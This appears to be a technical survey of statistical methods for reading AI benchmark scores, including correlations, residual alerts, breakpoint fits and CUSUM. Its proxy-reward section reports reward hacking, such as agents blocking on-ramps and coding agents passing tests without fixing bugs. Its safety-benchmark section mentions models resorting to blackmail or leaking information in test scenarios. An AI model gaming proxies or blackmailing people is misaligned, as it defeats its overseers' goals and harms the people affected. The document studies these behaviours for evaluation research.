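Differences between laboratories can create correlations that don't exist within any of them. Suppose one laboratory's models average 40 points on each of two benchmarks, and another's average 60 on both. Within each laboratory, scores on the two benchmarks are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 5. With equal numbers of models from each, the pooled correlation is 0.8. If the first laboratory catches up on both benchmarks, the correlation drops to zero, even though the relationship between the two abilities hasn't changed. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) raises the same concern about model families, which differ in architecture and training data, so it also reports correlations separately for each family.

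Replacing benchmarks can also look like a change in the models. In Krakauer's five-benchmark battery, HumanEval has a weight of 0.45 on the first component, about the same as the other four. When he adds MMLU-Pro, HumanEval's weight falls to 0.20, which he describes as part of a shift over time. But the sample also shrinks from 19 models to nine, so the drop could come from the added benchmark or the lost models.

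Correlations between benchmarks also depend on their format. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested whether benchmarks rank models similarly because they are meant to measure the same concept or because they use the same format. It compared multiple-choice questions, open answers with an exact solution, and open answers graded by another model. Sharing a format was associated with an increase of 0.28 in the correlation, twice the 0.14 for sharing a concept. Replacing a multiple-choice benchmark with one graded by a model could therefore weaken a battery's correlations even if both test the same ability.

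### Evidence from larger samples

Desai and colleagues ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks themselves, which avoids most of the gaps in published scores. They repeated their analyses separately for the 27 models released before October 2024, which is close to the start of Krakauer's last period, and the 26 released after it. Their main findings held in both groups. For example, knowledge and reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with each other as with benchmarks of their own kind.

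This is evidence against a complete reorganization, but a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. If two benchmarks correlated at 0.8 in the older group, their correlation in the newer group would have to fall to about 0.27 for Fisher's test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Desai and colleagues also limited answers on multiple-choice benchmarks to five tokens, which leaves little room for written reasoning, the ability that Krakauer suspects adds a dimension.

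A general factor is still dominant among recent frontier models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. Of 548 model configurations, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks, which included tests of paid professional work and tool use. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept one factor. The 79% can't be compared directly with Krakauer's 64% because the benchmarks differ, but the results give no sign that the general factor has split into several since reasoning models appeared.

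Zhu also found that one factor misses useful information. With linear methods, three factors predicted scores on a left-out professional benchmark better than one did, but with decision-tree methods, one factor did better. The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better. So secondary dimensions can exist even when they don't pass parallel analysis. But Zhu analyzed a single snapshot, which doesn't show whether those dimensions are new.

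Sha and Zhao followed SWE-bench Verified over time, using results from 134 coding agents, which are programs that let a model edit and test software. As the average solve rate rose from 25% to 66%, effective dimensionality fell by 28%. This trend disappeared when they looked only at the 70 tasks, out of 500, on which the variance of the results had changed by less than 20%. The apparent narrowing therefore seems to come at least partly from tasks that nearly every agent had learned to solve.

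When 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are sorted by total score and analyzed in groups of 500, effective dimensionality falls from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rises to 2.52 among the strongest. The best models seem to differ from one another in more ways than the models just below them. But the groups are ordered by performance rather than date, so this pattern does not directly show a change over time. Choosing models with similar totals also changes the correlations between their scores.

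### Remedies and what they cost

An analyst can remove a shared trend by fitting a line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysing what remains. In Krakauer's five-benchmark data, this reduces the first component's share from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stay positive, so the general factor isn't just a product of time. Zhu found a drop of similar size, from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variance that the benchmarks share. (Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points in advance and reported the 14.9-point result as a failed prediction.)

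Detrending removes real progress along with the rest of the trend. If all developers adopt a new technique at the same time, detrending may remove the change the evaluator wants to detect. A straight line also fits badly when scores rise slowly, then quickly, then level off near the maximum. A lower share after detrending doesn't itself show a change over time. To test for one, the analyst has to compare detrended correlations from an earlier and a later period.

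Keeping the test battery fixed prevents new benchmarks from changing the result, but it requires running old tests on new models. Tests also become less useful as models master them. For example, when Sha and Zhao checked only the tasks with stable variance, they left out 86% of the benchmark.

Desai and colleagues accounted for related models by resampling whole families rather than single models when calculating confidence intervals for correlations. A result that depends on one large family will vary widely between resamples. The intervals are usually wider as a result, but they reflect the uncertainty more accurately. This method requires knowing which models are related.

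An analyst can compare two periods with a permutation test, which works like the shuffling test for success rates but shuffles the period labels among the models. If some models are related, shuffling the labels among individual models gives misleadingly small p-values, so the analyst should shuffle them among whole families. With three families in each period, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a one-sided p-value can't be lower than 0.05.

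What gets shuffled matters within a single period too. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports scores for 45 systems on 13 tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09 after controlling for each system's average on the other tasks. Pairs of tasks from the same group of abilities still averaged 0.38, compared with 0.07 for other pairs. Shuffling the labels of the 78 pairs gave a p-value of 0.009. But each task belongs to 12 pairs, so shuffling the tasks would have been a stricter test.

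Item-level data allow a finer comparison. Desai and colleagues fitted one IRT model with a single ability for two benchmarks and another with a separate ability for each, then tested how well each model predicted answers left out of the fit. Separate abilities improved the accuracy measure by only 0.011 for knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement was 0.062 for benchmarks that test whether an AI model refuses harmful requests and benchmarks that test whether it refuses harmless ones. An evaluator could run this comparison on AI models from before and after a suspected change.

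Collecting these data took about 1,050 hours on Nvidia H200 GPUs. Adding more items also can't make up for having too few models. Desai and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals for this comparison by resampling items, so they don't show how much the result would change with a different set of models.

### How many models a convincing test needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% level, Fisher's test requires roughly 3 + 2 × (2.8/d)² models in each period, where d is the difference between the transformed correlations.

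| Change in a correlation | Independent models needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.73 | 57 |
| 0.90 to 0.80 | 116 |
| 0.80 to 0.70 | 297 |

Confirming the fall that Krakauer reports between his two middle periods would therefore take about 114 independent models, and he had 15. Desai and colleagues' 53 models come from 31 families, and Zhu's 96 configurations include the same model at different reasoning settings, so neither sample is fully independent. Averaging over many benchmarks could somewhat reduce the number of models needed, while checking many pairs for any change would increase it.

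The Open LLM Leaderboard nominally has enough models, and a large sample does help. After removing the effect of model size, Kearns could distinguish six factors there, one more than before. But many of those models are near copies, and the leaderboard covers only open models. It could confirm a shift among small open models but would provide little evidence about frontier models.

### Whether any shift came before the headline scores

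None of these studies shows that correlations changed before headline scores did. The closest candidate is the fall from 92% to 80% in Krakauer's data, among models released mostly before the first reasoning models. The fall might count as an early sign if it were real, but Fisher's test gives it a p-value of 0.42, and a shorter period with more similar models could also explain it.

CUSUM used data up to 2025 to place a break in early 2024, so that break isn't an early alarm either. The first component's share peaked around the release of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and an analyst at the time couldn't have known it would then fall.

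Sha and Zhao's results have the same problem. On SWE-bench Verified, the second component separates agents from before and after the start of 2025 almost perfectly, with an accuracy measure of 0.97 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. They attribute this to a change in how agents navigate code. But they calculated the component from both groups together, so it could appear only once the newer agents were in the data.

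A headline score can also show a change sooner than a correlation can, because one strong model is enough to raise the score, while estimating a correlation takes several. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model released in September 2024, had the highest score on the general factor of all the models in Krakauer's five-benchmark sample. Its improvement over earlier models on MATH was visible immediately. After more than a year of further releases, Krakauer had four models with complete data from the new period and had not confirmed a second factor.

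Correlations could still give a warning if a new ability appeared first in weaker or specialized models, which would do unusually well on a few benchmarks without setting records. To test this, an evaluator would have to fix the set of benchmarks and the alarm threshold in advance, use only the scores available on each date, and compare the date of the alarm with the date the best headline score jumped.

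## Scores that depart from the expected pattern

It can take dozens of new models to confirm that a correlation has changed, but an evaluator can spot a single unusual model as soon as its scores appear by predicting each score from the others. The difference between the actual score and the predicted score is called the residual.

Suppose 30 earlier models average 60% on benchmark A and 68% on benchmark B, and their scores on the two correlate at 0.9. The line that best predicts B from A is:

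predicted B = 20 + 0.8 × A

The earlier models' scores on B typically differ from this line by 4 points. A new model scores 70% on A and 88% on B, where the line predicts 76%, so its residual is +12 points. Adding it to the sample lowers the correlation only from 0.90 to 0.89. If an earlier model had scored 90% on B, the new model's score wouldn't be a record, and only the residual would show that it was unusual.

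Whether 12 points is a lot depends on the prediction interval, the range that should contain a new model's score 95% of the time if the old pattern still holds:

prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the typical error, n is the number of earlier models, x is the new model's score on A, and x̄ is the average of the earlier models' scores xᵢ. The multiplier t is about 2.05 for 30 models. The interval is 76 ± 8.5, so a score of 88% falls outside it. The last term widens the interval for models far from the average, to ± 9.4 for a model that scores 90% on A. New frontier models usually score near the top of the range, where the prediction also depends most on the relationship staying linear. Even if nothing has changed, one score in twenty will fall outside its interval, so an evaluator who checks a model on 20 benchmarks should expect about one false alarm.

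An evaluator who has scores on many benchmarks can predict each score from a combined index. Epoch AI publishes curves that show the expected score on each benchmark for a model with a given ECI. The benchmark being predicted is best left out of the index, because otherwise an unusual score changes its own prediction. For example, if the index is the plain average of four benchmarks and a model scores 20 points too high on one of them, its residual on that benchmark is only +15, and it wrongly appears to be 5 points too low on the other three.

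### Specialization and "Claudiness"

Residuals often show what a developer has concentrated on. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* predicted from its overall capability, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. The paper calls this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google more for multimodal tasks. Its predictions were fairly accurate on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, with an average R² of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for all benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

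Burnham found a similar pattern across many benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in late 2025. He ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the ECI. The first component had positive weights for every benchmark listed and captured about half the variance. The second had positive weights for tests of computer use, simulated office work and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights for tests of video understanding and visual physics and for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on the second component were all Claude models, so he named it "Claudiness". The five that scored lowest all came from OpenAI.

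The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. The data also had many gaps, which Burnham filled using the scores of the five most similar models. Those models often come from the same developer, so this step could strengthen patterns specific to one developer, and the component might mostly reflect a few choices by Anthropic.

Burnham uses the result to compare two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. He considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

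A new Claude model with a high coding residual may be following the same pattern as earlier Claude models. An evaluator could compare it with them to see whether the residual has grown. Two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the highest Claudiness scores, but this doesn't show that evaluators could have detected the pattern early, because Burnham, like Sha and Zhao, calculated the component from older and newer models together.

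### Claude Mythos Preview on cyber tasks

An index for one subject can show a jump that would be less visible in a general index. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To check this, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI.

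The expected score can also come from a trend over time instead of from the model's other scores. Epoch AI fitted a line to cyber scores since early 2025 and converted each model's distance from the line into months. For example, if the line rose by one point a month, a model seven points above it would be seven months ahead. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both intervals exclude zero, but they overlap, so they don't show on their own that Mythos Preview was further ahead than GPT-5.5.

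Some early comparisons found little difference between the two models. Some evaluators tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave to its partners in April. Many of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, meaning the models scored too close to the maximum to differ much. The gap became clear on newer, harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

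A benchmark can saturate well below 100%. In ExploitGym, models must exploit a known vulnerability to run their own code on a system, but its creators estimate that this is possible for only 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. By that measure, a model that scores 60% has solved 92% of the solvable tasks, so an index based on a maximum of 100% would greatly underestimate the model's ability.

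The evidence for a jump was much stronger for exploiting vulnerabilities than for finding them, and few of the benchmarks tested finding them. A count of discoveries can rise far above its trend because people are searching harder. The number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

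Epoch AI published the index on 11 June, about two months after Anthropic announced the jump, so it gave no early warning. It was more useful for testing a developer's claim and narrowing it to one skill. It also doesn't show that Mythos Preview was unusually specialized, which would depend on whether the model was further ahead on cyber tasks than on other tasks.

### An alert based on two benchmarks

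Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, proposes an alert that needs only two public scores. Using 34 models from ten developers, he fitted a line that predicts GPQA Diamond from SWE-bench Verified:

predicted GPQA Diamond = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified

The two scores correlate at 0.72. Amin interprets a positive residual as an emphasis on reasoning and a negative one as an emphasis on coding. He recommends following up on any residual of more than 10 points in either direction.

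Amin's predictions have a typical error of 8.2 points. Guessing the average GPQA score for every model would give a typical error of 11.9, so knowing the coding score reduces the error by less than a third. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 22% of the 34 models, or seven or eight, will have errors above 10 points by chance, and his table contains eight.

Amin's 95% prediction interval, at ± 16.2 points, is wider than the alert threshold. It is 1.96 times the typical error, and including the uncertainty in the fitted line would widen it to about ± 17.5. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model with a residual of −26.2, falls outside the interval. Amin's main example, Claude Sonnet 4.6, falls inside it with a residual of −13.1.

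That example also depends on a disputed score. Amin's table gives Sonnet 4.6 a GPQA score of 74.1%, but Anthropic reports 89.9% in the model's system card. With Anthropic's figure, the residual is +2.7. Amin also describes Claude Opus 4.6 as a recovery from Sonnet 4.6's low score, but the same system card refers to Opus 4.6 as already released.

Sonnet 4.6 is a clear outlier among the 15 models in the table that score above 75% on SWE-bench Verified. Its residual is −13.1, while the other 14 have residuals between −2.6 and +6.6. Amin's interval is too wide for strong models because it has the same width for every model and includes the much larger errors of weaker ones. An evaluator who used a narrower interval for strong models would probably have investigated Sonnet 4.6 and found the conflicting GPQA scores.

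Differences in settings can also produce residuals. Amin lists GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort. Its GPQA scores are 84.2% and 92.0%, but its SWE-bench score is the same for both. The residual therefore changes by 7.8 points, almost as much as the typical error, although the weights are identical. An evaluator who takes one score from a high-effort run and the other from a low-effort run could mistake the resulting residual for specialization.

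The alert also can't flag unexpectedly high GPQA scores once models approach the maximum. For a model that scores above 85% on SWE-bench Verified, the line predicts more than 90% on GPQA, so even a perfect GPQA score can't produce a residual above +10. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Amin fitted the line, already scores 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

The first reasoning models offer a test of whether the alert can detect a new kind of ability. OpenAI's o1-preview has a residual of only +5.7, below the threshold. The later o1 exceeds the threshold with +10.6, but so does DeepSeek-V2.5, an ordinary chat model, with +11.2. These residuals also come from a line fitted mostly to later models. Amin counts only five models from before 2025 in his data, too few to fit a useful line when o1-preview appeared.

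Amin reports that five models released in April 2026 all fell within the prediction interval, but the interval is more than 32 points wide, so scores could easily fall inside it. He also compares the residual to a magnetic field acting on a material, and the fitted line to a boundary between phases of matter. These comparisons are his interpretation of an ordinary linear regression, which would give the same residuals without them. Amin says that the residuals show what changed but not why.

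### When a proxy and its goal diverge

Some pairs of measures should agree because one is a proxy for the other. Developers often train a system on a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that usually correlates with what they want. If the proxy reward keeps rising while performance on the real goal stalls or declines, the system may be exploiting the proxy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

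In one simulation, a few self-driving cars shared a road with human drivers, and the goal was to shorten everyone's commute. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because commutes are usually shorter when traffic moves faster, but the cars trained to maximize it learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely while the drivers behind the blocking cars waited indefinitely.

In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward, but optimizing the proxy reduced the true reward.

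| Environment | True reward, base policy | After optimizing the proxy | After optimizing the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model training | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

They also prove how much true reward a policy must gain, given how far it has moved from the base policy:

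gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from those of the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. The true reward must have risen by at least 0.19 if χ² is 2, but it may have fallen by as much as 0.25 if χ² is 4. The same proxy gain is therefore weaker evidence of a true gain when the system has changed its behaviour more.

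Laidlaw and colleagues use this result to prevent reward hacking by penalizing policies that move too far from the base policy. An evaluator can use the same idea to decide when to measure the real goal again. Measuring it can be difficult, because developers use proxies when the goal is hard to measure. For the language model, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model to represent the true reward, and found that, with enough optimization, a system could exploit this model too.

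Coding agents have the same problem, because automated tests are a proxy for code that a project's maintainers would accept. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 50% of tasks and the maintainers would merge 40% of its solutions. After more training, it passes 70%, but they would merge only 35%, so it has become less useful to the project despite its higher test score. It may have learned to pass the tests without fixing the bugs, or it may have become better at fixing bugs but worse at following the project's style. Someone has to read the rejected code to find out which.

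A smaller gap can appear without any exploitation. If a developer picks the best of many checkpoints by proxy score, part of that score is probably luck. If the proxy and the real goal have a correlation of 0.8, a checkpoint 2.5 standard deviations above average on the proxy should be about 2 standard deviations above average on the real goal, so a shortfall of half a standard deviation is normal. A decline in the real goal while the proxy rises is much stronger evidence of exploitation.

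Unclear instructions can also create a gap between two measures. CyberGym asks a model to crash a program through a specified vulnerability. Epoch AI notes that frontier models can cause some kind of crash more than 95% of the time, but a crash counts only if fixing the specified vulnerability would have prevented it. Epoch AI suspects that the prompt doesn't make this clear enough. If so, a model could lose points for using a different vulnerability even if it could have used the specified one.

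### Safety scores that follow capability

Other pairs of scores correlate even though they are supposed to measure different things. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. It used the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as each model's capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark. The table gives some results for chat models, with safety scores oriented so that higher means safer.

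| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

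For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The fraction depends on their list of safety benchmarks, which is broad and includes GPQA because its creators intended it for research on supervising very capable AI systems.

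A score's correlation with accuracy can depend as much on the metric as on the property being measured. Ren and colleagues used MMLU to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy.

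In more recent studies, the relationship still depends on the test. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone AI agents are to unsafe behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and a model's Chatbot Arena rating. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of these benchmarks, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores. The correlation was only 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe.

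R-Judge's official metric, F1, has a separate flaw. A program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues could score, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

More capable models can score higher on one safety test but lower on another. Wang and colleagues put models in fictional scenarios where they could resort to blackmail or leak information. Models with more knowledge, measured by MMLU and GPQA, tended to behave less safely, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models.

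A correlation with capability can seem to disappear simply because more models are tested. Among the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, specificity on R-Judge correlated with MMLU at 0.85. With 20 models, the correlation was the 0.16 given above. Specificity and refusal of harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models it was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random samples of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

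If a large, stable sample showed a departure from the expected pattern, its meaning would depend on the benchmark. Suppose TruthfulQA scores have followed capability for years, and a new model scores far below what its capability predicts. The developer may have trained the model to please users at the expense of accuracy, or the evaluator may have changed the grader. If the model scores far above the predicted score, its training may have targeted misconceptions or included the test questions. Neither result would show how the model behaves as an agent.

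An unexpectedly low score from a capable model on WMDP, a benchmark of dangerous knowledge, would be good news if the developer had removed that knowledge. But a model that knows the answers and refuses to give them could get the same score, and a jailbreak might then recover them. The evaluator could test for this by trying to elicit the answers in other ways.

A weak correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues point out, because a benchmark that assigned scores at random would have no correlation with capability. Agreement with another test of the same behaviour would be better evidence. Wang and colleagues found this for AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. After they adjusted for MMLU and GPQA scores, its safety score still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models. When they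 resampled the models by developer, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the two tests probably measure something in common beyond general knowledge, but how much is uncertain.

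## Detecting a change in the pace of progress

An analyst can check whether successive models are improving faster than before by plotting an index such as the ECI against release dates and seeing whether the line has become steeper. Residuals can identify an unusual model, but they don't show whether the pace of progress has changed.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with a two-piece linear fit. It keeps only frontier models, meaning those that had the highest score when they came out, and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint b:

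score = a + s₁ × t, up to time b

score = a + s₁ × b + s₂ × (t − b), after time b

The computer tries different breakpoints and keeps the one with the smallest squared errors. The slope ratio, s₂ / s₁, is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it, so a ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled.

The ratio depends heavily on where the breakpoint goes. Suppose a developer releases a frontier model every three months, and the first seven score 100, 104, 108, 112, 116, 120 and 130. Scores rise by 16 points a year across the first six models. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses a separate line for each segment and includes the breakpoint model in both.

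| Breakpoint | Scores in the late segment | Late slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 4 | 112, 116, 120, 130 | 23.2 | 1.45 |
| Model 5 | 116, 120, 130 | 28 | 1.75 |
| Model 6 | 120, 130 | 40 | 2.5 |

The fit also can't distinguish a faster pace from a single jump. If the next two models score 134 and 138, gaining 4 points each as before, the ratio for a break at model 6 falls from 2.5 to 1.45. In that case the pace never changed, but nobody could have known this from the first seven scores.

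### Detection in simulated data

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests the method on simulated progress with a known breakpoint. In a typical simulation, 600 models appear over ten years, and each is evaluated on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Their true capability rises in a straight line with some random noise, until the pace doubles at the start of 2027. The analysis uses only the benchmark scores, excluding those below 5% or above 95%. It estimates the models' capabilities, fits two lines to the frontier, and raises an alarm if the ratio of their slopes exceeds a threshold.

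With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months when all models accelerated. Noise affected detection speed the most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection 4.1 times slower on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and the method took slightly longer to detect an eightfold acceleration than a fourfold one.

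Two to three months is a very short time in which to detect a change in slope. At the paper's historical pace of 0.55 units a year, doubling the pace for three months would add an extra 0.14 units. That equals the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in the paper's fit, where the ten best models are within about 0.2 units of each other.

This speed comes with a high false alarm rate. When the simulated pace stayed constant, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. So some of the quick detections would probably have happened without any acceleration. The paper recommends using the method to flag periods for further investigation, together with other evidence. It describes the method as ad hoc and suggests that techniques from sequential testing might do better.

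### How often an alarm would be right

The false alarm rate alone doesn't determine what share of alarms are false, because that share also depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 observation windows contain a real acceleration and the method catches 90% of them. It then correctly detects 90 accelerations, and any alarm in the other 900 windows is false.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are correct |
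|---|---|---|
| 14% | 126 | 42% |
| 38% | 342 | 21% |
| 54% | 486 | 16% |

In this example, the method is better at ruling out an acceleration than at finding one. At the average rate, an alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 21%, so only about one alarm in five is correct. The absence of an alarm lowers the probability to 1.8%.

The base rate is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If one window in three contained an acceleration, 54% of alarms would be correct. Nobody can estimate the true rate well, because the index covers only a few years and contains one clear candidate for an acceleration.

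### The acceleration of 2024

That candidate is a breakpoint in April 2024 (March in a figure caption). On data from 2023 onwards, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a pace of 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. The paper's threshold was 2, so even this acceleration would not have triggered an alarm. A threshold of 2 is a poor choice for detecting a doubling, because an unbiased estimate of a true ratio of 2 comes out below 2 about half the time.

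Two other estimates are similar. Adding the sparser data from before 2023 gives a ratio of about 1.7, with a break in mid-2024. The research organisation METR tracks a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes humans. METR found that the time horizon may have started doubling every four months in 2024 instead of every seven, which is 1.75 times as fast. These estimates cover many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

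The breakpoint gave no early warning, since finding it required data from models released more than a year later. A straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have underestimated the next year's progress only slightly. The paper attributes the underestimate mainly to reasoning models, but o1-preview, the first of them, came out about five months after the breakpoint. The two dates can still be compatible, because when scores jump suddenly, the best fit of two joined lines may place the breakpoint before the jump. The breakpoint therefore doesn't reliably date the cause.

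Searching for the date of a change makes the change look more significant than it is, because the search picks the date at which random variation looks most like a change. In a test for a shift in the average of a long series, the usual test statistic has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level if the analyst fixed the date in advance. If the analyst tried every date in the middle 70% of the series and kept the one with the largest statistic, that statistic has to exceed about 8.7. This second version is called the Quandt likelihood ratio test. The exact thresholds differ for a change in slope, but searching raises them too. An analyst can avoid the problem by choosing the date before looking at the scores, for an outside reason such as the release of the first reasoning model.

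### The choice of scale

A slope ratio stays the same if someone shifts the index or stretches it evenly, so it doesn't matter that the published ECI uses different units from the paper. But the ratio can change completely if the new scale bends the old one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates its capability score C to METR's time horizon with a formula that fits well (R² = 0.85):

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

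Suppose capability rises steadily by 0.55 units a year, starting from GPT-4's score of 1.60:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1.60 | 2.15 | 2.70 |
| Time horizon | 4 minutes | 29 minutes | 218 minutes |

On the capability scale, the models improved at the same rate in both years, a slope ratio of 1. In minutes, they gained 25 in the first year and 189 in the second, a ratio of 7.6. Neither scale is the natural one, so an analyst who says that progress has accelerated needs to specify the scale.

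Benchmark scores don't determine which scale to use. The paper's model fits the scores about equally well with a logistic curve (R² of 0.864) and with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% (R² of 0.868). The paper doesn't report whether the ratio of 1.95 also holds with the straight line.

The estimated pace also depends on which benchmarks are included. Across the paper's 100 refits of the index, each with benchmarks dropped at random, the overall pace ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year. If the slopes before and after the break each varied independently by the same percentage as the overall pace, a ratio of 1.95 would range from roughly 1.4 to 2.5. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each segment contains fewer models than the whole series. An acceleration in 2024 remains likely on this scale, but its size is uncertain.

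### Adding up small departures

Krakauer looked for a break in benchmark correlations using the cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which comes from factory quality control. The test adds up small deviations in one direction until their total is unlikely to be due to chance.

To apply it to an index, an evaluator fits a trend line to past frontier models and calculates how far each new one is above the line. Dividing by the standard deviation of the past models' distances gives a standardized distance x. After each release, the evaluator updates a running sum:

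new sum = max(0, old sum + x − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and is usually half the size of the shift that the evaluator wants to detect. The evaluator raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h. In this example, k is 0.5, h is 5, and scores shift upwards from release 5 on:

| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
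| Distance x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 5.5 |

No single model reaches 2.5 standard deviations above the trend, but the sum passes 5 at release 9, the fifth after the shift. CUSUM also estimates when the change began, using the first release after the sum was last zero. Here that estimate is release 3, two releases too early.

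A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. The next table shows averages for k = 0.5 when the evaluator watches for shifts in both directions. The values in years assume four frontier releases a year.

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 releases (5 years) | 4.4 releases (1.1 years) |
| 3 | 59 releases (15 years) | 6.4 releases (1.6 years) |
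| 4 | 168 releases (42 years) | 8.4 releases (2.1 years) |
| 5 | 465 releases (116 years) | 10.4 releases (2.6 years) |

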